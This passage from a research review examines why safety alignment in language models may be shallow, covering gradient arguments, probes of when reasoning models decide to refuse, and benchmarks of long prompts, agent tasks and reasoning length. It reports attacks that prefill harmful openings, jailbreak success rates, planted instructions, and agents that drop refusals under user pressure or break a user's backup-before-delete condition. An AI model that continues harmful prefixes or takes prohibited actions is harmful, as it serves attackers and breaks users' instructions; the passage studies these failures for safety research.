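Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of language models to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on the rest changes the model little. This argument covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which use fixed examples and have no explicit harm score.

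A model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits barely alter the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the next token in the example has a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the table of each probability's sensitivity to each logit has a squared size below $2\epsilon$. The token then contributes at most on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to the gradient. In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is one minus the token's probability. It is 0.98 for a refusal word that the base model gives a probability of 2%, and 0.01 for one that it gives 99%.

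Lyu and colleagues tested how confident base models are by running Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the average probability of the next token rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off around 0.5, whereas the proof requires values near 1. Lyu and colleagues present this as a "soft" version of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well.

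When $\epsilon$ is 0.5, though, the mathematics no longer explains much. The push on the correct token's logit is half the maximum, and the bound $2\epsilon$ equals 1, which every softmax distribution already satisfies. A refusal also has far more late tokens than early ones, so the late tokens' combined effect could be larger.

Training on the late tokens may still not make the model any safer. If the probability at a late position is split among several ways of continuing a refusal, the gradient there changes the distribution mainly by training the model to prefer one wording over another.

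The proof that late tokens stay near the base model over many training steps also assumes a limit on the total size of the updates. If early positions respond to an update no more strongly than the proof allows late ones to, a limit that keeps late probabilities within 0.01 of the base model's also keeps early ones within about 0.15. Safety training changes the probabilities of refusal openings by much more than that, so the proof applies better to early training than to the finished model.

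The most direct measurement of gradients by position comes from the opposite of safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the loss and gradients at the start of fine-tuning were much larger on the first few tokens than on later ones. The continuation argument predicts this, since the chat model gave harmful openings little probability but could continue them once they were there. The evidence would be stronger if someone had measured the same thing during safety training.

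The same tendency can also make a model abandon a refusal. Lyu and colleagues cut refusals off at random points, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let two chat models continue. The attack success rate was above 75%, by a generous criterion that counted any continuation without a stock refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens.

### Does the signal weaken with distance?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argue that training changes the early tokens most because models predict step by step. In their account, later tokens depend on longer contexts, so their gradients are diluted as they pass through the network. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive contributions from many terms of the loss.

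This account is the least convincing of the four. In a transformer, the loss at token 300 passes back through the same number of layers as the loss at token 3. The same weights produce both predictions, so there is no separate set of early parameters to receive a stronger signal. The argument would also apply to any kind of fine-tuning, yet developers train reasoning models on traces thousands of tokens long, and those models learn far more than how to begin a trace.

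Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position but do not report measuring it. They found that the KL divergence between an aligned model and its base model fell from about 1.8 to 0.5 over about 20 tokens. They also counted "base-favoured tokens", which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned one. In harmful contexts, they found about 45 of these at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts.

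Base-favoured tokens exist whenever the two models' distributions differ, because each distribution's probabilities add up to one. They don't by themselves show that training is unfinished, although the researchers interpret them that way. If a model thoroughly learned to avoid a harmful word, that word would become base-favoured. Most of the base-favoured tokens the researchers found were punctuation and formatting. Their counts also come from comparing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the base model of a different release, Llama-3.1, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with alignment.

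In a more informative experiment, they lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerates whatever alignment had changed. When the response was forced to begin with four harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most general tests moved by a point or two. Alignment had evidently changed the model only slightly beyond the opening, but in the direction of safety.

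### Late changes that do not add safety

Young's main analysis gives each position its own parameters. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so an update that makes refusals more likely at token 1 also changes the predictions at token 500. An appendix to the paper shows that predictions at late positions can therefore differ from the base model's even if those positions receive no gradient of their own. Past the harm horizon, this difference doesn't affect harm, because the earlier tokens have already determined the harm score.

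The appendix derives a testable prediction. Deep in a harmful text, an aligned model should show some KL divergence from its base model but be no more likely to switch to a refusal. Measuring KL alone would therefore not show that alignment is deep.

That caution applies to *SAVeR²*, which trains reasoning models for safety and reports a KL divergence that stays high across positions on safety data but is low on general data. It presents this as evidence of a deep change in both the reasoning and the final answer. The contrast between the datasets shows that the change is specific to safety prompts, but a habit of discussing safety rules at length would produce the same curve. Telling the two apart would require inserting harmful text at various depths in the model's output and measuring how often it recovers.

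Bach and colleagues, however, stopped the attacks by exaggerating what alignment had changed after the opening, so some of those changes must matter for safety. Shared weights had apparently carried some of the tendency to refuse past the first four tokens, though that is still far from 5,000 tokens into a trace. Young also acknowledges that the theorem describes where training applies pressure, which may differ from where behaviour changes.

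### The result depends on how harm is scored

The gradient at late tokens is zero only if early tokens fully determine the score, and many reasonable scores don't work that way. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a response as it appears and keeps its verdict once it has judged the response unsafe. With such a score, the verdict on a harmful response is final at the first dangerous passage, but the verdict on a safe response is final only at the end, since harm could still begin in the last sentence. The harm horizon is then the full length of the response, and late tokens carry a little harm information rather than none. A score that rises with each further step of a dangerous procedure would give the later steps a clear gradient.

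Real training uses a reward model, which estimates harm from limited data. Young notes that this model could have its own harm horizon because of how it was trained. For example, if it had learned to score responses by their first sentence alone, later tokens would get no gradient even when the real harm came late.

Scoring each token separately has a larger effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained models by scoring each token on the harm that followed it, and varied how many later tokens counted. The harm score after forced openings was 0.05 to 0.12 when one or two later tokens counted, and 0.33 to 0.47 when about 100 did. According to the paper, counting more tokens spreads the penalty over the whole opening, including the part that the experimenters had forced. A single score for the entire response spreads it even further. So at least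 part of the weakness after harmful openings comes from using one score per response, which developers can change.

A real training run also differs from the theorem, because the zero gradient is an average over all possible responses. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that when the only reward comes at the end and expected harm is estimated poorly along the way, most tokens in a response get credit of the same sign. In the three-token example, an exclamation mark at the end of a harmful response would receive the same penalty as the dangerous detail. Other responses cancel this out on average, but a finite run leaves some random drift in the late tokens.

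Finally, the analysis holds the prompt fixed, and Young gives no rule for combining results across prompts. The horizon might come within ten tokens for a plain request for bomb instructions, and much later for a long chemistry task whose purpose emerges gradually. A model could be deeply aligned on its training prompts but shallowly aligned on new ones.

### Where would the horizon be in a reasoning model?

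Developers usually score a reasoning model's final answer, which comes after a trace whose opening words often just restate the request. If the trace could still lead to either a refusal or a harmful answer after 4,000 tokens, the harm horizon lies beyond token 4,000, and the theorem predicts large changes deep in the text. The theorem therefore doesn't imply an early horizon, which is an empirical claim about a particular model and prompt.

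*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a small scale. The researchers had chat models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", then the reply, and trained the models with reinforcement learning. One version of the reward checked only the decision word and whether a reply followed. The KL divergence between the model before and after training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Even before training, forcing the decision to be "refuse" produced a safe reply every time. Removing the decision line from the format reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tried.

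So when the decision comes later than the first tokens, the effect of training can move there too. But Ma and colleagues set where the decision would appear, and their assessments were brief. In an ordinary trace, the model might lean one way and then the other, or never state a decision.

Monitors that check text as a model writes it give a rough idea of when harm becomes visible. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), one such monitor detected about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. For text that included reasoning, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives a detection rate of about 66.8% within the first 128 tokens. These figures suggest that harm often shows early, though about a third of the cases with reasoning were detected later or not at all. The figures don't locate the harm horizon, because a monitor can correctly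 flag a response before the outcome is certain, or flag harm late, and an unsafe sentence in a trace does not always lead to a harmful answer.

Long reasoning may weaken the training signal even if there is no early horizon. For a score that is either 0 or 1, the harm information of all tokens together is at most 0.25. If one token decided the whole score, $\sqrt{I_t}$ could be as high as 0.5 at that token. If the information were spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, $\sqrt{I_t}$ would be at most 0.005 at each. This makes the signal at any one token easier to lose in the noise that *S2T-RLHF* describes. The model could still learn, because small contributions can add up when many tokens push the shared weights in the same direction.

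How far into the trace training reaches can also change as training proceeds. Once a model refuses the requests it recognises in the first sentence of its trace, as DirectRefusal trains it to do, further reinforcement learning on those requests provides little training signal for states deep in the trace.

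## Where in a reasoning trace is refusal decided?

Whether short safety examples cover the states that matter depends on when a reasoning model decides to refuse or comply. Short examples may be enough if it decides in its first sentence, but not if the choice stays open for thousands of tokens. Three studies seem to disagree on the timing. Ri and colleagues could predict the outcome before the model wrote any of its trace. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, poorly aligned models looked set to refuse until the last few tokens of the trace, and then complied. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* places the decision near the first sentence in one model and spreads it across the trace in another. Differences between models can't fully explain the apparent disagreement, because all three studies include R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1.

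### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, which have 7 to 20 billion parameters. Their 2,500 harmful prompts were deliberately hard. Of these, 2,000 were disguised requests from a jailbreak collection, and experts wrote the other 500 to test risks to national security and public safety. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and GPT-OSS-20B with 26.5%. For the prediction test, the researchers added 6,750 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful. Each model answered every prompt once, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it as one.

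They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether the eventual answer would be a refusal. The probe used the final layer's activity at the first token of the trace. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the probe had to pick a label, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, averaged over refusals and compliances. A second classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than guessing.

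The signal appears late in the prompt. Probes predicted the outcome poorly at earlier points in the user's request, but their accuracy jumped near the end.

The probe detected more than whether a prompt was harmful. Its AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.97 with harmful and harmless prompts pooled. Qwen3-8B complied with most requests of both kinds, so a classifier based only on whether prompts were harmful would have scored about 0.6. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) also separates recognising harm from refusing, in a small test that used a method for putting a medical model's internal states into words. A safety concern appeared while the model was still reading for 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse, but also for all six harmful requests it went on to answer.

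A probe can predict refusal well even if the outcome is not yet fixed for many prompts, because it ranks different prompts against each other. Suppose a model always refuses 30% of prompts, always complies with another 30%, and settles the remaining 40% by a coin toss somewhere in the trace. A probe that could distinguish these three groups perfectly but not predict the coin tosses would have an AUROC of 0.92 and an average accuracy of 80%. Both figures lie within the ranges that Ri and colleagues found.

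### A late drop in the refusal signal

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* also uses a probe, but the researchers trained it on the last token before the answer. The refusal examples were harmful requests that the model had refused, and the compliance examples were harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers. They then applied the probe at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, levelled off at about the same level as in well-aligned models, and then dropped late in the trace.

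A high probe score in the middle of a trace is hard to interpret. In the training examples, every refusal concerned a harmful topic and every helpful answer a harmless one, so the probe could have learned to detect either refusal or harmful content. The researchers also never trained it on activity from the middle of a trace. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose between acting and abstaining, makes the general point that what a probe's output means depends heavily on where in the trace the activity comes from.

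The drop falls on the marker that closes the trace, which is the same text every time. Harmful content alone can't explain the drop, since the request is just as harmful in the middle of the trace as at the end. A late decision probably doesn't explain it either. The model chooses when to close the trace, and that choice may matter, but once it has begun the marker, the remaining tokens are practically certain. A token that was certain to come can't change the probability of a refusal, so it carries no harm information in the sense used in the previous section.

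More likely, the model uses these tokens to gather the results of its trace before answering. When the researchers cut traces short and inserted the marker early, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. The size of the drop therefore depends on what the model wrote before it.

Ri and colleagues measured how far apart the average internal states of refusing and complying traces were at each position, relative to the spread within each group. The separation was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end, both in their four main models and in five others, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This finding and the previous one can both hold, though they look opposite at first, if traces that end in compliance also get high refusal scores in the middle. The two groups would then look alike for most of the trace and separate at the end.

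*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* searches for the attention heads responsible for the drop by feeding each head's contribution at that position to the probe on its own. A small share of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. For comparison, two R1-distilled models with all their heads working had rates of 19% to 38% on the same two test sets.

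Switching off heads gives better evidence of cause than the probe's scores do. But the researchers switched off the heads at every position, which may have changed earlier parts of the trace as well as its last tokens. The tests also left out harmless requests, so they can't rule out over-refusal or a general loss of ability. When generating text, the researchers switched off no more than 3% of heads because switching off more could make the output break down.

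### Regenerating the trace sentence by sentence

Neither probe shows how the written trace affects the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this by holding the trace fixed. Four models each wrote five traces for every one of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each trace. An evaluator scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the trace had no influence, answers that shared a trace would vary about as much as all answers to the same prompt.

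| Average standard deviation of scores | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 0.212 | 0.230 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Same prompt and trace | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall comes from the small samples. If one of a prompt's 25 answers complied for reasons unrelated to its trace, the standard deviation would be about 0.2 over all 25 answers but under 0.1 on average within the groups of five. Small samples can't account for the 15-fold fall in GPT-OSS-20B, or for prompts on which some traces led to refusal every time and others to full compliance every time.

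The researchers then looked for where in the trace the outcome became settled. They cut traces after each sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each cut. They did this for two models, using 32 prompts per model sampled from those where the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation between the ten runs fell steeply over the first few sentences, often after the first, while in GPT-OSS-20B it shrank gradually over the whole trace.

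Small differences in a trace's first sentence could change the answer's score a great deal. On a prompt asking for instruction in identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers averaged 0.00 over 15 runs when the trace began with the observation that someone was asking about this, and 0.98 when it began with the model itself trying to work out how a person might do it. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same teacher, showed a similar pattern with the same sentences, scoring 0.13 and 1.00. Some openings were not decisive, with averages near 0.5 and wide variation between runs.

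OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, its method based on written safety policies, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B was only trained to imitate another model's traces. That could explain why refusal develops more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. But the two models differ in size and many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

A refusal can be decided early in the trace and still be predicted well from the first token. The researchers selected prompts whose outcome varied from run to run, which are the ones a first-token probe would do worst on. On most prompts, the outcome varied much less. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that the written trace also helps maintain a refusal in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The trace can therefore contribute to an outcome that is already predictable from an earlier signal.

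Ri and colleagues also sampled 32 answers per prompt with thinking and 32 without. Thinking changed the majority outcome on 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. It didn't make any model consistently better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three models tended to comply more with both kinds when they thought first, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

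### How much can the rest of the trace still change?

Ri and colleagues argue that thinking mostly completes a course set near the start. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers after each cut. If a share $\rho$ of the answers after a given cut are refusals, the variance of the outcome is $\rho(1-\rho)$, which is at most 0.25. The researchers multiplied this by four, so that the maximum is 1, and averaged it over traces:

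$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[4\rho(1-\rho)\big].$$

They call $V$ the continuation variance. In all four models, it was below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts.

Combined with Young's results, this would limit what the remaining tokens can do. The harm information of all tokens after position $k$ adds up to the variance left at that point:

$$\sum_{t>k} I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_k)\big].$$

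If a refusal counts as 0 and compliance with a harmful request as 1, the right-hand side is $V/4$. A $V$ below 0.2 would leave less than 0.05, out of a possible 0.25, for the last four-fifths of the trace and the answer combined. (Eight answers understate the variance by a factor of 7/8 on average, so the corrected limit is about 0.057.)

This calculation is valid only if the model kept thinking as usual after each cut, which it probably didn't. The paper describes sampling final responses after a truncated trace, and its appendix specifies that in a related experiment with the same kind of cuts, the model had to answer immediately. If the same was true here, $V$ measures how consistent the answer would be if the model stopped thinking at that point, but doesn't limit how much further thinking could change it.

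*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) separates these two quantities for mathematics problems. The commitment is the probability that an immediate answer would be correct. The verdict is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model finishes thinking. The verdict is a martingale, like Young's $h_t$, but the commitment can drift in a predictable direction. In one test, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction into traces that had already reached the right answer. Immediate answers were then right only 32.2% of the time, but when the model went on thinking, its final answers were right 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the false correction.

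For refusal, the gap could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model would always refuse if it had to answer at the 20% cut, but would comply half the time if it kept thinking. The measured $V$ would be 0, although the actual remaining variance would be 0.25.

There is some evidence of drift toward compliance. In most of the models Ri and colleagues tested, answers given immediately after the reasoning was cut off became more compliant as the cut moved later, although some of that change may have come before the 20% point. The clipped traces in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* had a similar effect. GPT-OSS-20B instead refused more with longer thinking. Making the models think past their natural stopping point changed little.

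The problem disappears at the 100% cut because there is no thinking left to skip, so a $V$ below 0.2 does limit the harm information in the answer itself to less than 0.06. By the time these models begin to answer, the trace has usually determined whether they will refuse. GPT-OSS-20B's answers hardly varied once the trace was fixed, and Young's analysis implies that further reinforcement learning on its final answer would mostly affect the trace.

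Even with the right sampling, a low average would be hard to interpret. A remaining variance of 0.05 could mean that one prompt in five is completely undecided and the rest are settled, or that every harmful request still has about a 5% chance of ending in compliance. The average can also be low before the model starts reasoning. On the prompts in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, GPT-OSS-20B's standard deviation of 0.045 implies a $V$ of at most about 0.09 before any trace is written. (Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so their variance is at most half their standard deviation.) Ri and colleagues used harder prompts, so more of them may have been undecided at the start.

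A fifth of a trace can also be a lot of text. In a 5,000-token trace, it is 1,000 tokens, which is longer than most of the public safety examples.

Ri and colleagues' findings about visible deliberation also depend on the sampling. For 500 prompts, they had three frontier models label each sentence of the traces as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched sides at least once. The researchers sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after. In about 74% of cases, at least 95% of the answers before the switch already agreed. Between 71% and 92% of switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers.

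Most of this apparent deliberation therefore had no detectable effect on what the model would have answered at that moment, though it could still have affected the thinking that followed. Labelling errors probably inflate the share of switches without effect, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences. When a switch had a significant effect, it was in the expected direction 87% to 98% of the time, so some of the deliberation was real.

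The choice of method can change the result considerably, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B. The model's immediate answers were already fairly consistent a fifth of the way through the trace, but when researchers let it continue thinking, the outcome settled only gradually. The second result comes from 32 prompts chosen because their outcomes varied, so neither result describes typical use. To estimate $q$, the share of harmful requests that a model settles deep in its trace, more directly, researchers could let models continue thinking from fixed token positions on prompts not selected for variable outcomes.

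For requests like those in these studies, $q$ is probably small, because the harm is usually clear from the prompt. It could be much larger for long tasks whose harmful purpose becomes clear only gradually.

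## Does refusal weaken as the text gets longer?

Length alone usually makes little difference to whether models refuse a plainly harmful request. This differs from the simplest prediction, which is that models refuse less reliably as the text grows if their refusal training covers only short texts. Researchers have tested long prompts, long tasks and long reasoning, mostly in separate studies. The larger failures occur when a long text also hides the user's aim, gives an attacker more chances, or places a rule far from the action it governs.

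### Long prompts

In the long-context test by Fu and colleagues, surrounding a plainly stated harmful request with unrelated text lowered the average rate of safe responses only slightly, and Gemini-3-flash accounts for more than half of that decline. When the models had to infer the harmful aim, the average fell further, from 55% with no added text to 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. The table gives the rates for seven of the models. The figures for inferred aims are averages over three versions of the test.

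| Model | Plain, no added text | Plain, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 92% | 36% | 26% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 100% | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
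| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Almost all of the average decline for inferred aims came with the first 16,000 tokens, and quadrupling the length to 64,000 lowered the average by only about one more point. Three of the 15 models were safer at 64,000 tokens than with no added text. If refusal weakened as states became less like those in training, the decline would probably be steadier, although the effect could have levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

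The test counts a response as unsafe only if it fully serves the harmful aim. To give such a response, a model must have found the relevant information and understood what it added up to, so forgetting can't explain these failures. But a vague or mistaken answer counts as safe, which may make models look safer on plain requests than they are. GPT-oss-20b handled plainly stated harmless requests correctly 95% of the time with no added text, but only 75% of the time when the researchers hid them in 64,000 tokens of text. It responded safely to 99% of the plain harmful requests at that length, but in some of those cases it may have missed the request.

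### Long tasks

An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through software tools, has more opportunities to do something harmful in a longer task. Let $h_k$ be the probability that it does so at the $k$-th opportunity, given that it has behaved safely until then. The probability of at least one failure in $n$ opportunities is

$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - h_k).$$

An agent's risk at opportunity $k$, written $h_k$, is its chance of failing there if it has not failed earlier. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* that if $h_k$ never falls below some fixed $\epsilon > 0$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ opportunities is at least $1 - (1-\epsilon)^n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If the risk is 1% at each opportunity, the agent has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 opportunities. Failure is not inevitable if the risk shrinks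 fast enough. With $h_k = 2^{-k}$, for example, the agent has about a 29% chance of never failing.

An agent's total failure rate can therefore rise with length even if the agent is just as likely to fail at the hundredth opportunity as at the first. Refusal weakens with length only if $h_k$ itself rises, for example because early mistakes lead the agent into unfamiliar states.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in 35 simulated settings, such as finance, customer service and software operations. In the adversarial runs, a simulated user or misleading material in the environment pushed the agent towards an action its policies prohibited. The benchmark contains over 2,500 runs, which average 14.7 turns. When the researchers raised the limit from one turn to the full task, the share of adversarial runs that ended in a prohibited action rose from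 5% to 22% for GPT-4o, from 12% to 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 18% to 58% for Mistral Large 3.

These increases are smaller than a constant risk per turn would produce. If GPT-4o had a 5% risk of failing on every turn, about 54% of its runs would have failed within 15 turns. The actual figure implies an average risk of about 1.4% per turn after the first. But the runs most likely to fail tend to fail early, which lowers the average risk among those that remain. Refusal could therefore have weakened within individual runs, and we can't tell from the totals whether it did.

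Asif and colleagues also looked at when failures occurred in 16 unsafe runs. None came in the first four turns, so a four-turn test would have missed them all. Half had come by turn 11, and the last came at turn 19. However, 14 of the benchmark's 22 types of attack proceed in stages, often starting with harmless requests. If the simulated user doesn't make the prohibited request until turn 10, the agent can't fail earlier, however reliable its refusals are. The 16 runs are also unlikely to be typical, because the one-turn test produced some failures.

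Refusals that the agent later abandons are better evidence of weakening, because the agent has already declined once. GPT-4o initially refused in 57% of adversarial runs, but later carried out the prohibited action in 27% of those. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76% of runs and later carried out the action in 8% of those. Mistral Large 3 initially refused in only 20% of runs and later carried out the action in 60% of those.

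Length is only one possible cause of these reversals. After a refusal, the simulated user could reword the request or claim that a manager had approved it. When the researchers hid the agent's replies from the simulated user, GPT-4o's overall rate of unsafe runs fell from 22% to 11%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 4% to 1%. In a separate comparison, they kept the conversation but removed the lasting effects of the agent's actions on files, approvals and other records. GPT-4o's rate was then 15%. The simulated user's persistence and the changing environment therefore both contributed to failures that could be mistaken for effects of length if only turns were counted.

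Small differences between the strongest models are unreliable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the paper reports that 4% of adversarial runs went from refusal to a prohibited action, but that only 2% of adversarial runs ended in a prohibited action, so the two figures can't describe the same set of runs.

### Rules stated early in a conversation

Shen and colleagues separate length from most of these other causes. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to delete a file but to make a backup first. Later, the user asks it to resume the task, either repeating the condition or leaving it out. The conversation in between is either short or contains about 6,000 tokens of harmless talk on other subjects. The researchers ran every scenario in all four combinations, five times for each of seven models. The user was never malicious, and the condition stayed in the model's context throughout.

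The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the condition.

| Model | Short, repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
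| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

For six of the models, most failures were caused by the combination of a long conversation and a user who didn't repeat the condition. Either one alone did little harm. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, but it struggled with the tasks in general and made no meaningful progress in half of the runs in the hardest combination.

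Shen and colleagues also compared matched runs of the same scenario. In 11.5% of the pairs for GPT-5.5, the agent completed the task safely after a long conversation with a reminder but unsafely without one. The rate ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. Leaving out the reminder lowered GPT-5.5's rate of safe completion by 12.4 percentage points after a long conversation but raised it by 1.0 after a short one, a difference of 13.4 points. For all seven models, leaving out the reminder had a worse effect after a long conversation than after a short one, with differences ranging from 5.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 36.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

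The task is the same in each combination and nobody conceals an aim, so neither difficulty nor hidden intent can explain the result. The remaining explanation is that the model fails to apply an earlier instruction. This could loosely be called forgetting, although the experiment doesn't identify what happens inside the model. The experiment tests only one long length, 6,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the failures keep growing beyond that. It also doesn't show whether the same amount of the model's own reasoning would have the same effect as conversation.

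### Longer reasoning

The results of an early experiment don't fit a simple decline with length. In early 2025, Jiang and colleagues took reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and varied how much they thought before answering. To shorten the thinking, they inserted either an empty trace or a single sentence saying that the question needed little thought. To extend it, they stopped the model from closing its trace until it had tried to do so ten times or had written 10,000 tokens. The table gives the rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT, then on a set of disguised requests from WildJailbreak.

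| Thinking | 7B model | 32B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty trace | 99.7% / 89.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 98.8% |
| One sentence | 94.2% / 64.0% | 99.7% / 92.4% | 99.7% / 94.8% |
| Default | 36.4% / 49.6% | 50.5% / 57.2% | 55.3% / 67.2% |
| Extended | 42.2% / 52.0% | 76.4% / 58.8% | 86.9% / 73.6% |

Both shortening and extending the thinking gave better results than the default. On the disguised requests, extending it helped by only two or three points, which could be chance with 250 prompts.

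The empty trace had some advantage in the grading, because the researchers judged the trace and the answer together. Across their R1 models, 22.4% of StrongREJECT responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, and a model that writes no trace can't fail this way. This advantage is too small to explain the 7B model's 63-point gain.

The result suggests a coverage gap, but the gap depends more on whether the model reasons at all than on how long it reasons. With an empty trace, the model answers right after the request, as a chat model does in ordinary safety training. The 70B model started from a chat model that had this training. But the 7B model started from a mathematics model and gained just as much, so earlier safety training may not be the whole explanation.

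At about the same time, OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reported that more reasoning usually helped models resist attacks. The researchers varied the reasoning effort of o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. When the models had clear instructions, such as to solve a sum and ignore any instructions in a marked passage, the attack success rate generally fell towards zero as reasoning effort increased.

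For harmful requests, robustness rose almost steadily against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks but hardly changed against an automated attacker that kept rewording its requests. The researchers attribute the second result to ambiguity, because the rewording often removed the harmful intent and answering the new request may not have broken OpenAI's policies. In a separate test, 40 human attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to jailbreak o1-preview at the lowest effort level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level succeeded on 36% of tries when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

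The same study gives a reason not to infer cause from the length of a trace. Higher effort settings went with safer behaviour, but at every setting except the lowest, responses with unusually long reasoning had a higher attack success rate than those of typical length. Within a setting, length depends on how the model responds to the particular prompt, and a confusing prompt could cause both long reasoning and failure. This also limits what one can conclude from Jiang and colleagues' earlier finding that unsafe responses tend to be longer.

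Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, directly set how long 12 open-weight models reasoned, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut off the reasoning at the budget and added the word "Wait" if the model stopped early. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed with the budget, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that later thinking rarely changes a course set early in the trace.

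By contrast, QwQ-32B's rate of ignoring planted instructions rose from about 35% to 75% as its reasoning budget grew. The prompt in that test gave the model an explicit rule, so it could use the additional reasoning to apply that rule, whereas a model may not need much reasoning to recognise a plainly harmful request.

Wu and colleagues also graded the traces separately from the final answers. For harmful requests, the share of safe traces fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the budget grew. Part of this fall comes from length alone, because extending a trace can add unsafe text but can't remove what is already there. As with long tasks, the share of unsafe traces can rise even if the risk per token stays the same. The final answers, which most users see, did not become less safe.

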